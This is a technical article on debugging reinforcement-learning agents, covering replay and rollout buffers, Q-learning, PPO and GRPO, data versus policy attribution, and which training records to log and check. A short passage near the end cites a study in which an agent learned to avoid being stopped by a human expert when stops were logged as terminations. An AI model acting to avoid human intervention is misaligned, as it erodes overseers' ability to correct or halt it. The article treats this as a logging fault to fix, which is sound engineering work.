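# Debugging reinforcement learning by explaining its training data as well as its trained policy

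## How a reinforcement-learning agent learns from stored experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play video games, to control robots and to improve the answers of language models. The program is called the agent, and it acts on an environment, such as a game, a robot's surroundings, or a set of mathematics problems with a program that checks the answers. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The training software stores these exchanges and uses them repeatedly to adjust the agent.

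When a trained agent behaves badly, an engineer can look for the cause in the neural network that chooses its actions or in the stored records used to train it. To look in the records, the engineer needs to know something about where they come from, how long they are kept and what the training software does with them.

### Policy, return and action value

The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, it uses to choose an action in each state. An experience, which many papers call a transition, is the stored record of one step of interaction. It contains the state, the action, the reward, the next state, and whether the episode (one game, or one attempt at a task) ended there.

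The agent aims for a high return, the sum of its future rewards. A discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward according to how far off it is. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the shorter route gives a higher return. With a discount factor of 0, the agent would pursue only the next reward.

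An action value, or Q-value, is the estimated total future reward of taking a particular action in a particular state. An agent with good action values can act well by picking the highest one, with an occasional random action so that it goes on exploring. Q-learning is the standard way to estimate them. After each experience it applies this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

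Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target. The difference between the target and the current estimate is the temporal-difference (TD) error.

The textbook page *Q-learning* in Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents works through the update on a small grid, with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. After a few moves, the agent's value for going up from state s2 is 0.36. It tries to go up again, but stays where it was and receives a reward of −100. The target is −100 + 0.9 × 0.36 = −99.68, and the new value is 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × (−99.68) = −19.65. On the next try the move succeeds, and the value rises slightly to −15.07. The −100 comes from a real hazard in the grid, but the update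 would have been the same if a broken sensor had produced it.

A table of values works for a grid but not for a game in which every screen image is a different state. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which DeepMind built to play Atari games, replaces the table with a neural network trained towards the same kind of target.

### Replay buffers

DQN stores every experience in a replay buffer and trains on random draws from it, so it can learn from the same experience more than once. The buffer has a fixed size, and once it is full, each new record replaces the oldest. Random draws help because neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical, and neural networks learn poorly from long runs of near-copies. Di Castro Shashua, Mannor and Di Castro (2022) proved in *Analysis of Stochastic Processes through Replay Buffers* that uniform random draws weaken the correlation between successive training batches.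 Q-learning can use old records because it is off-policy, meaning its target does not depend on which policy chose the action.

A record stays in such a buffer for a long time. DQN keeps the last million experiences and makes one update for every four new ones, so the oldest record comes from a policy 250,000 updates out of date (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020, *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*). Each update draws 32 records, so the average record is used eight times (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015, *Prioritized Experience Replay*). Repeated use increases the effect of a faulty record. Drawing the −100 record from the grid eight times, with no other record in between and the other actions in s2 still at zero, would bring the value of the "up" action to about −83.

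Reusing stored experience more heavily has since become normal. According to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025), top-performing agents commonly make four or more updates per environment step, whereas DQN makes one every four steps. At DQN's batch size, four updates per step would mean 128 draws per record.

### Rollout buffers

On-policy methods learn only from data collected by the current policy or a very recent version of it. Each run of the policy is called a rollout, and the rollout buffer stores the rollouts from one round of training. The training software empties the buffer after that round's updates.

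Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the best-known method of this type. It runs the current policy for a set number of steps and uses a learned value function to help estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. PPO then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any action's probability far from what it was under the policy that collected the data.

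The clipping rule makes even brief reuse safe. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested it on seven simulated robot tasks in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The average score was 0.82 with the best clipping setting and −0.39 without clipping, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. Their Atari runs collected 1,024 records per round, from eight copies of the game running for 128 steps each, and passed over them three times in batches of 256. Each record was used in three of the round's twelve updates before it was discarded. On robot tasks they made ten or fifteen passes.

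*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models without a learned value function. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If right answers score +1, wrong answers score −1, and one answer in a group of eight is right, the right answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38.

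The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64 answers per question and made a single update after each round of sampling, so it used each answer only once. This is still the standard practice, but it is wasteful because generating the answers takes most of the computing time. Several groups have therefore begun to add replay. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, kept individual answers for up to ten training steps and mixed them with fresh ones. On their largest model, with four billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.66 percentage points over plain GRPO. When they instead drew old and new answers from a single pool, the same model did worse than with plain GRPO. The difficulty is that stored answers go stale as the policy changes, and their age is only a rough measure of how stale they are.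 *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) tested whether stored groups of answers were still compatible with the current policy. Older groups failed more often, but some of the youngest failed too.

### Fixed logs

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a log collected beforehand, perhaps from human operators or an older controller, and never acts during training. Every record stays in the log throughout training, and how often the agent trains on it depends only on how many passes the engineer makes through the log.

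Missing data matters more here than in the other settings. The maximum in the Q-learning target covers every available action, including actions that nobody took in the log. If the network overestimates the value of one of these actions, the maximum selects that overestimate and the update passes it back to earlier states. An agent that could act would try the action, get a lower return than predicted and correct the value, but an offline agent can't do this. *Efficient Robotic Manipulation Through Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning and Goal-Aware State Information* (2021) describes the result as serious overestimation, and *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that values can be arbitrarily wrong for actions far from those in the data.

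### How this data differs from a supervised dataset

A supervised dataset, such as a set of labelled photographs, exists before training starts, and its labels do not change while the network learns. A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own data, except in the offline case. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, call this a circular dependency, because experience changes the policy and the changed policy determines what experience comes next. A record therefore affects the agent both through the update it drives and through the data the agent collects afterwards.

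In the grid example, the −100 makes the estimated value of going up from s2 very low, so an agent that follows its values will mostly avoid that action and rarely see the good outcomes that would correct the estimate. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, and real training runs end long before that guarantee is much use.

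The learning targets are also less reliable than labels. The −99.68 in the worked example combines −100 from the environment with 0.32 from the agent's own table. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping, and it lets an error in one state's value spread to the states that lead there. PPO's advantages depend on a value network that is still learning. In a small grid game, Hu and colleagues found that many of the records most harmful to learning had an advantage of the wrong sign, so training encouraged a poor action or discouraged a good one.

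GRPO avoids the value network, but an answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. The correct answer that had an advantage of 2.65 as the only success among eight would have an advantage of 0.38 if seven of the eight were correct. If all eight were correct, its advantage would be zero and it would not affect training.

### Where a fault can enter

A fault can enter at any of seven points, and the stored data gives evidence of some much more readily than of others.

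| Where the fault enters | Example | Trace in the stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A simulator lets a robot's arm pass through a table | Yes: physically impossible next states |
| Reward | A checker accepts wrong answers | Yes, but only a reader who knows the task will notice the mismatch |
| Logging | The end-of-episode flag is missing, or actions sit one row away from their states | Yes: fields that contradict each other or the environment |
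| Coverage | The agent has almost never tried braking | Yes, as a gap in the whole store; no single record is wrong |
| Sampling from the buffer | Training keeps returning to a few records and neglects the rest | No, unless the software also logs its draws |
| Target estimates | The value network overrates a dead end | Partly: PPO stores its advantages, while Q-learning computes targets afresh at each update |
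| Code | A sign error in the loss, or the wrong discount factor | Often none |

A reward can also go wrong during a run that began well. *DeepSeekMath* notes that as the policy improves, the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise it, so it retrained the reward model on new samples mixed with 10 per cent of historical data. Sometimes the software discards information needed to debug the reward. The Atari agents in Schaul and colleagues' experiments clip rewards to between −1 and 1 for stability. If a buffer stores only the clipped number, nobody can tell afterwards whether a reward of 1 was originally 1 or 400.

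Coverage depends on which records the buffer discards as well as on what the agent tries. Fedus and colleagues trained agents with buffers of ten million records and limited the age of the oldest data to either 2.5 million or 250,000 updates. The lower limit raised scores in most of their 14 Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are very rare, it sharply reduced scores, apparently because agents that trained only on recent data could not find the reward.

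Sampling faults are harder to see because every record in the buffer may be correct. Schaul and colleagues proposed prioritised replay, which draws records with a large TD error more often because the agent should have more to learn from them. The simplest form always draws the record with the largest error, so a record with a small error on its first draw may never be drawn again before the buffer drops it. Their final version gives every record some chance of being drawn and uses weights to correct the bias from uneven draws. It still updates a record's priority only when it draws that record. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) points out that almost all the priorities in a buffer are therefore out of date at any moment.

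A bug in the training code, such as a sign error in the loss, can ruin an agent even when its stored records are flawless. An engineer who finds nothing wrong in the buffer still has to test the code separately.

### Feature attribution and data attribution

Feature attribution explains a trained network by scoring how much each part of an input, such as each pixel of a game frame, contributed to the network's output. Data attribution instead scores how much each training sample contributed to the network's behaviour.

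SHAP, a popular method of feature attribution, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide credit among contributors. Data Shapley applies the same idea to training samples. The most direct form of data attribution removes a sample, repeats the training and measures what changes. For the agent on the grid that no longer goes up from s2, feature attribution would show which parts of the description of s2 lower the value of that move. Data attribution would identify the record containing the −100, and an engineer could then check whether the hazard was real or the sensor had failed.

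## What an explanation of the policy leaves out

Feature attribution and data attribution answer different questions about an agent's decision, and an engineer has to ask two more to repair the agent. Suppose an agent that learned to drive in a simulator brakes and steers left at a junction where the engineer expected it to drive straight on. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) asks whether such an agent learned not to drive straight on from an earlier attempt that ended off the road, from the penalty it received for that, or from both.

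### Four questions about one decision

- Why did the network give this output here? Feature attribution answers this, for example with scores for the car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane. Other methods summarise the policy in short video clips or imitate it with a readable decision tree. All of these are policy explanations. They need the trained agent, and sometimes its environment, but not its training records.
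- What does the stored data contain? An engineer finds out by inspection, which means counting, plotting, searching and reading the records. How often did the car drive straight on at this junction, and what rewards followed?
- Which data does the output depend on? This is the job of data attribution. Hu and colleagues, for example, score each record in PPO's rollout buffer by how far its update pushed the policy towards the chosen action, though only within a single round of training.
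- What would change if the data were different? To find out, the engineer has to edit the log, train again and compare the two agents.

The result of that last experiment depends on how the data is edited. In one of the cases that Irfan and colleagues examined, deleting a single record of a run that went straight off the road made the agent choose to drive straight on. When they kept the record and deleted only its penalty, the agent still braked and steered left. They replayed a fixed log, so their result does not cover the different data that a newly trained agent would have collected.

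### Two logs that produce the same values

A small example shows why answering the first of these questions does not answer the others. In one state the agent can go left or right, and either action ends the episode. Going left gives a reward of 0.5 and going right gives 1, so the agent should go right. Both action values start at 0. With a step size of 1, each Q-learning update sets an action's value to the recorded reward.

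In log A the agent has tried both actions, but a fault recorded the reward for going right as 0, so the update gives Q(right) = 0 + (0 − 0) = 0. In log B the recording works, but the agent has never tried going right, so Q(right) is still at its initial value of 0. Both logs give Q(left) = 0.5 and Q(right) = 0, and both agents go left.

The two agents need different repairs. For Log A, the repair is to correct the reward, because more exploration with the faulty recorder would only add more zeros. Log B has no reward to correct, and its agent needs to try going right.

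| Question | Answer for log A | Answer for log B |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the network give this output? | Right's value, 0, is lower than left's, 0.5 | The same |
| What does the data contain? | Records of both actions, with a reward of 0 for every right | Records of left only |
| Which data does the output depend on? | The records of left | The records of left |
| What would change if the data were different? | Correcting right's reward to 1 makes the agent go right | Adding one correct record of right makes the agent go right |

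Any method that uses only the trained values receives the same input for both logs, so it must give the same explanation for both and cannot recommend the right repair in both cases.

Data attribution does not find the fault in log A either. Removing the records of the action "right" changes log A into log B and leaves every value unchanged, so their leave-one-out influence is zero. A gradient-based score would also be zero, because a record with no TD error causes no update. Yet these are the records that need correcting. Counting the records for each action distinguishes the two logs, but it cannot show that the zero rewards in log A are wrong. An accurate log from an environment where "right" really earns no reward would look exactly the same, so somebody has to know the true reward or check it.

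The example shows that identical trained values can come from faults that need different repairs, but not that this happens often. It relies on the faulty reward being equal to the starting value. If both values had started at 2, an agent that had tried only left would have gone right next and discovered the better reward. In a neural network, unlike a table, actions share weights, so training on left usually shifts the output for right as well. Two networks trained on these logs would therefore probably not match exactly.

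The example also does not cover methods that use more than the trained values. A count of how often the agent had tried each action would be enough to tell the two logs apart. Some methods use stored data, as when an engineer computes SHAP scores on replay samples, but stored states without their actions and rewards would not help here, because both logs contain the same single state.

Policy explanations are still useful in this example, because in both cases the explanation correctly points to the low value of right. An engineer who knows that right gives a reward of 1 would see that this value is wrong, but would still have to look at the log to find out why.

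Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed more generally that different datasets can lead to almost the same network in supervised learning. They replaced batches of training examples with other batches that produced nearly the same update, and so reached nearly the same weights without the original examples. They searched for these substitutes deliberately, because they were concerned that a company could pretend to have deleted someone's data. Their result therefore doesn't show how often different datasets lead to nearly the same network by accident.

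In practice, some actions do keep their starting values throughout training. Irfan and colleagues trained a table-based agent on CliffWalking, a grid task in which a step right from the start goes over a cliff. Full training gave that step a value of −109.17. When they left out the records of bad events, the value stayed at 0, so the step looked attractive and the agent kept falling off the cliff until time ran out. Their driving agent had a milder form of the problem. In 5 of the 47 decisions they explained, it chose an action whose value training had never updated.

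### How well policy explanations reveal faults

Much of the early evidence concerns saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over an input image to mark the pixels that most affect the network's output. Researchers can make one by blurring or masking small regions and measuring how the output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how researchers used these maps to explain agents. Of the 46 claims they found in 11 papers, only three had further experimental evidence behind them.

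They then ran their own tests on Atari games, using versions in which they could move objects and edit the score. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and many people believe that trained agents aim at tunnels through the wall. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which seemed to support this. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the map should have stayed bright around the tunnel wherever it was. But the brightness faded when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and grew when they shifted them to the right.

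In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. These changes altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, so the network did depend on the score, as the map suggested. However, the brightness of the score followed much the same pattern in every version, so it gave little indication of how badly each change would hurt the agent.

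The map also could not show why the agent used the score. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward, or, because Amidar plays out the same way each time, it might have memorised which action to take at each score. Stored training frames would help, since an engineer could check how closely each score matched a particular position in the maze. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing the game.

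A faulty reward, as in log A, is more like a wrong label in a supervised dataset. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether feature attribution can reveal wrong labels in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained an image classifier to tell birds from dogs after flipping the labels of 10 per cent of the training images. For a mislabelled image, they compared this network's heat map with that of a network trained on the correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical, across all the methods they tried, including a version of SHAP. An engineer would have had little chance of spotting the wrong label from the heat map, probably because the animal occupies the same part of the picture whatever its label.

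The same methods were much better at revealing another fault. Adebayo and colleagues put every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified them with 97 per cent accuracy even when they contained no animal, and the heat maps clearly highlighted the background.

Even so, people did not make good use of the explanations. In a study, 54 participants rated whether they would recommend selling this network, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5. The median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the explanation method. Participants rejected the network with the wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see its wrong predictions.

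Two years later, the same group tested a more realistic case, in which the engineer is not told what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) trained networks that relied on an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. Feature attribution highlighted the tag when the test image contained one, but gave no reliable warning when the image did not. It also highlighted the tag in networks that did not rely on it, which would lead an engineer to look for a fault that was not there.

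They also ran a study with 200 participants. No explanation method led participants who weren't warned about possible irrelevant cues to reject the faulty networks conclusively. Among those who were warned, only one method worked, a test of whether the network uses a concept the user names in advance.

Those results are also a reason for caution about data attribution. One of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested ranked training images by their influence on a prediction. It could find training images with the tag only if the user had already chosen a tagged test image. So an engineer who examines the training data instead of the network still needs some idea of what might be wrong.

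All of this comes from image classifiers and applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for wrong rewards but weaker for gaps in exploration, because a classifier does not determine which images it is trained on.

### Explaining behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Some of the confusion over policy explanations comes from not specifying what they explain. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things to explain: the action the agent takes (behaviour), the return it actually gets (outcome), and an estimate of that return (prediction).

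In one example, a car follows road signs that each give a direction and a distance. The sign at the first junction points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. The sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car turns as directed each time. Each turn has a reward of -1 and arriving has a reward of 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

With two features, the Shapley value of the direction is

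φ(direction) = ½ [v(direction) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(both) − v(distance)]

Here v is the quantity to explain, given only the features in brackets. At the first junction the three explanations come out like this:

| What v measures | v(nothing) | v(direction) | v(distance) | v(both) | φ(direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: actual return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
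| Prediction: estimated return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |

The direction makes the car more likely to turn right. It doesn't affect the return, because turning left leads to a route of the same length. But it lowers the estimated return, because a sign pointing right means the car is still at the earlier junction.

The contrast is sharper in tic-tac-toe, where a perfect agent always draws against a perfect opponent. Every position therefore has the same estimated return, and every square gets a prediction score of zero. The outcome scores still pick out the two opposing marks that the agent has to block. An engineer who read the prediction scores as an explanation of the agent's play would wrongly conclude that no square affected its choice of move.

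Beechey and colleagues write that the explanation of behaviour depends only on the policy, "not on how it was derived". It therefore works for any policy, but it cannot distinguish log A from log B. An explanation of outcomes uses returns from the real environment, so it might show that the agent is missing out on reward, but it would show the same loss for both logs.

### The case for explaining the policy

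Explaining a policy can reveal faults that are very hard to see in the data. In the bird and dog experiment with the false backgrounds, every label was correct. Someone looking through the images might notice that all the birds were in the sky, but a large dataset contains many such regularities, most of them harmless. Examining the network shows which ones it uses. The score in Amidar is a similar case, since it was presumably correct in every training frame.

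Explanations of the policy also work when the training data is no longer available. Both PPO and DQN discard old records during training, and an engineer who receives a trained agent from another team may never have had that data.

A policy explanation also has the advantage of describing the agent as it runs. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai et al., 2026) lists several faults that might appear after training. A controller for a data centre's cooling system might train on summer weather and then have to work in winter. A temperature sensor might start to read 5°C too high. If the sensor drifts only after training ends, every record in the training log is correct, and the engineer has to look at how the network is handling its current inputs.

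Some evidence suggests that these explanations help people find and fix real faults. Rachum and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Olson and colleagues with a Space Invaders agent that could not see the position of its own ship. When participants looked at altered game screens that would have made the agent choose a different action, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent. Rachum and colleagues also cite LEGIBLE, a 2025 method that diagnoses and repairs a policy without retraining it, and which raised total reward by up to 273 per cent on a simulated driving task.

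Letting users ask their own questions may also help. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared ASQ-IT, a tool that lets users search for clips of particular behaviour, with a fixed video summary of the agent. According to Rachum and colleagues, people with the fixed summary made more correct guesses about the fault at first, and those with the interactive tool did better only after they had checked their guesses repeatedly.

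The record is weaker for language models. Rachum and colleagues report that when investigators looked for hidden problems in a model, most methods that examine its internals did no better than questioning the model on the same budget. They also expect explanations to sometimes make debugging worse by drawing attention to a real symptom rather than the cause.

The proposed benchmark, EvalXRL, would test this directly by giving an AI coding agent a broken reinforcement-learning agent and one explanation method, then measuring how much of the lost performance the repair recovers. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means full recovery. The August 2026 paper describes the design and has no results yet. None of the seven types of explanation method it lists is data attribution, so the planned tests would not show whether explaining the data helps more than explaining the policy.

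### Faults that correct records can hide

A bug in the training code can leave every record correct. One of the faults planned for EvalXRL is a discount factor of 0.3 where the designer intended 0.99. The agent collects treasures on a grid, where large ones are worth 10 and small ones are worth 1. With the intended setting, a large treasure four steps away is worth 9.61 and a small treasure one step away is worth 0.99. With the faulty setting they are worth 0.08 and 0.3, so the agent goes for the small one. The log would show the agent repeatedly collecting small treasures and receiving the correct reward each time, but nothing in it would identify the discount factor as the cause.

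Optimiser faults can be just as hard to see. If the learning rate is a thousand times too small, the buffer fills with accurate records while the network barely changes. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), whom Rachum and colleagues cite, report that small details of PPO's code can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

A fault can also damage the network after it has learned correctly. Adebayo and colleagues imitated one such bug by resetting layers of a trained image classifier to random weights, starting from the output end. Inspecting the training data would not have revealed the fault, because the data was unaffected. Several feature-attribution methods also failed to reveal it, producing almost the same heat maps as before. In their user study, people rejected a network with a reset top layer because its predictions were wrong. Comparing the weights in use with a saved copy would have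 identified the cause directly.

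## What to record during training, and the first checks to run

Replay buffers and rollout buffers both discard their records, so an engineer has to decide what to save before training starts. The debugging log has to be a separate file that the software only appends to.

### What to save

| Save | Reason |
|---|---|
| State, action, reward and next state, including the last state before a reset | Every later check starts from these |
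| One flag for "the task ended" and another for "time ran out" | Learning targets treat the two differently |
| Record number, episode, step within the episode, and training step | They put the records in order and expose duplicates |
| Policy version, and whether the policy, random exploration or a teacher chose the action | They give the record's age and show how much the agent explored |
| Probability of the chosen action when the agent took it | PPO compares it with the current probability |
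| Value and advantage estimates | A later version of the value network would give different ones |
| Each part of the reward before clipping, and the version of the reward code | A total can hide one part rising while another falls |
| Step size, discount factor and other settings | Nothing in the experiences reveals them |
| Random seeds and software versions | Repeating the run depends on them |
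| Checkpoints (copies of the networks, saved at intervals) | An engineer can use them to recompute estimates or restart training |
| Record numbers in each training batch | They show how often training used each record |

Most of this data takes little space. A screen in DQN has 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 bytes, so a million experiences need about 7 gigabytes if the log stores each new screen once. DQN draws each experience eight times on average, and logging those draws adds about 32 bytes per experience.

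Irfan and colleagues kept a log of this kind for their driving agent. For every update, they saved the experience, the episode and step, the step size, whether the agent or a teacher had chosen the action, and a label for any event such as a collision. With this log and the starting table, they could rebuild the trained table exactly by replaying the updates. They needed the step sizes because these shrank as an action's value was updated, from 1 at the first update to about 0.25 at the tenth.

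In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small language model with GRPO and wanted to score individual answers by how much they had contributed to a new habit. But instead of the answers' text, the training logs held hashes, which are short codes that can confirm whether two texts match but can't be turned back into text. Nautiyal had to generate new answers from a saved checkpoint and score those, so the scores did not apply to the answers that had trained the model. The results also varied between sets of new answers, with one score at 0.624 on one set and 0.526 on another from the same checkpoint, where 0.5 is chance.

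Saving the random seed does not replace saving the data, because the seed may not reproduce the same run on another machine. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the same seed gave identical weights in repeated runs on one machine but not on two different machines. The outputs of two builds of the same physics simulator already differed in the last binary digit at the first step.

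### Checking that the log is true

The environment often runs as a separate program, sometimes on another machine, and values can change on their way to the training software. Gou and Lu deliberately introduced such faults while training PPO agents on four simulated tasks. For example, they replaced states, actions or rewards with zeros or the previous step's values, or set the end-of-episode flags incorrectly.

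Learning curves rarely revealed the faults. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both learning-curve checks, 723 also produced policies that scored within the normal range. These faults matter a great deal for data attribution because the log no longer matches what happened in the environment, though they might not bother an engineer who only wanted a working agent.

Their remedy was to keep one record at the environment and another at the training software, and to compare the two step by step. This caught all 585 faulty runs in which they tried it and identified the first wrong value in each. Any such fault is by definition a difference between the two records, so the more useful result is that keeping them added about 3 per cent to the training time on Pendulum, where the agent swings a rod upright. Comparing the records cannot expose a fault inside the environment itself.

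### Faults that practitioners report

Surveys of real faults suggest where to look first. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) examined 761 forum posts and bug reports and found 27 faults specific to deep reinforcement learning, which they grouped into 11 types. They also asked 19 developers and researchers which types they had encountered. Missing exploration was among the most familiar. Of those surveyed, 89 per cent had encountered it, and 63 per cent called it both serious and hard to fix. Missing or wrongly detected ends of episodes had affected 58 per cent.

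*μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,787 posts, focusing on people who used established software instead of writing their own algorithms. Its 48 fault types include wrong end-of-episode flags, badly sized replay buffers and episodes that always start in the same state. Both surveys rely on faults that somebody noticed and asked about, so they probably undercount faults that go unnoticed.

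### Rewards and impossible values

The easiest check is to list the smallest, largest and most common values of every field, treating each part of the reward as a separate field. This reveals missing numbers, joint angles that the robot can't reach, and rewards outside the range the designer intended.

A range check can't catch a wrong value that falls within the possible range. When Gou and Lu replaced every reward on Pendulum with zero, the logged return was 0, the best possible score on that task, but the policies' actual returns were between −1,639 and −1,196. Counting the distinct reward values would show that the reward never changed. If the reward comes from a formula, the engineer can also check it by recomputing it for a few hundred records.

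The next step is to add up each episode's rewards and compare the total with the return the software reports. Version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments, had a setting that left the first reward out of the statistics for every episode after an environment's first. In Gou and Lu's test, episodes with rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 had a reported return of 14 instead of 15.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) suggests different first checks for different symptoms in language model training. If the reward stays at zero, the engineer should check whether answers in the same group ever get different scores, and whether the code that extracts the final answer works. If the reward rises while test results fall, the engineer should check each part of the reward separately. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

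### Episodes that a time limit cut short

An episode terminates when the task ends, as when a walking robot falls, and is truncated when the software stops it at a time limit. The robot would have received more reward if a truncated episode had continued, but there is no more to come after a termination. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail in reinforcement learning.

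With an end-of-episode flag d, the Q-learning target becomes

target = r + γ (1 − d) max Q(s′, a′)

where d is 1 after a termination and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it never falls, its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Suppose the agent has already learned this value when the time limit stops an episode.

- With the correct flag, d = 0, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 and the value stays where it is.
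- With the wrong flag, d = 1, the target is 1. The TD error is 1 − 100 = −99, and with a step size of 0.1 the value falls to 90.1.

Later updates raise the value again, but not all the way. If every upright state has the same description and each episode lasts 200 steps, one record in 200 has the wrong flag. The average value then settles where V = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × V, which gives 66.9 instead of 100. With a limit of 1,000 steps, it settles at 91.0.

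The opposite mistake is to record a fall as a truncation. The target then includes the value of the next state, which should be treated as zero. Some code makes the error worse by using the next state in the buffer, which belongs to the following episode (*rl-triton*, 2026). If that episode starts with the robot upright and a value of 100, a fall with no reward gets a target of 99 instead of 0.

The effect of wrong flags on behaviour depends on the task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained agents on a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, and stopped every episode after three steps. The agent learned to head for the larger reward from anywhere on the grid when the flags were correct, but went to the nearest goal when they were wrong. In a second grid, a larger replay buffer made learning much slower with wrong flags but hardly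 affected it with correct ones. The states in which time runs out change as the agent improves, so old records with wrong flags become increasingly misleading.

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that handling time limits correctly raised total reward by about 10 to 20 per cent on simulated walking robots. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that a human expert could stop. When the software recorded each stop as a termination, the agent learned to avoid being stopped, even though the fine-tuning reward was fixed at zero, and its success rate collapsed. Recording the stops as truncations solved the problem.

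Neither the learning curves nor the episode statistics revealed the same fault on Pendulum, where Gou and Lu marked every time limit as a termination. All three runs passed both learning-curve checks, and the number, lengths and returns of the episodes were all correct.

An engineer can find the fault in a log by listing the episodes whose length equals the time limit and checking their flags. A separate test should cover the code that uses the flag. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short program that checks that the target equals the reward alone wherever d is 1. The faulty record in the example would pass that test because the flag is wrong but the code handles it correctly.

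A time limit can also be part of the task, as in a match of fixed length. Then d = 1 is correct, but Pardo and colleagues advise adding the remaining time to the state. Otherwise the same state has different values early and late in the match, and the agent can't tell which one applies.

### Duplicates, untried actions and old samples

Two records with the same episode and step number mean the software saved one experience twice, so uniform sampling will draw it about twice as often as other experiences. Records with identical contents but different numbers may be separate experiences, since a deterministic game can repeat itself exactly. Within an episode, each record's next state should match the state in the following record. If it doesn't, the software has probably lost a step or paired an action with the wrong state.

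Counting how often the agent took each action in each state reveals gaps in coverage. If there are too many states to count individually, the engineer can group them by a few readable features, such as speed and distance from the goal. The count should also separate actions chosen by the policy from random ones. Nikanjam and colleagues describe a DQN agent for CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, that got stuck at a low reward. Its developer had left out exploration, so the agent always followed its network, and a log of how each action was chosen would have shown no random actions.

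A record's age is the number of updates since the policy version that produced it. In standard PPO, a record from an earlier round means the software did not empty the buffer. In a replay buffer, the oldest record's age should match the buffer's size and update rate, so a DQN record more than 250,000 updates old would need explaining.

Old records do not always harm learning, so an engineer cannot use one age limit for every run. In *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Zou (2017) analysed a toy game in which the agent moves along a line. When each update drew ten records from the buffer, learning was best with a buffer of about 250 records and worse with much smaller or larger ones. When each update drew 40, larger buffers were always better.

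### Large temporal-difference errors

The last check needs a checkpoint as well as the log. The engineer uses that one checkpoint to compute every record's TD error, then sorts the records by the size of the error. Stored priorities from prioritised replay are a poor substitute because most of them are out of date.

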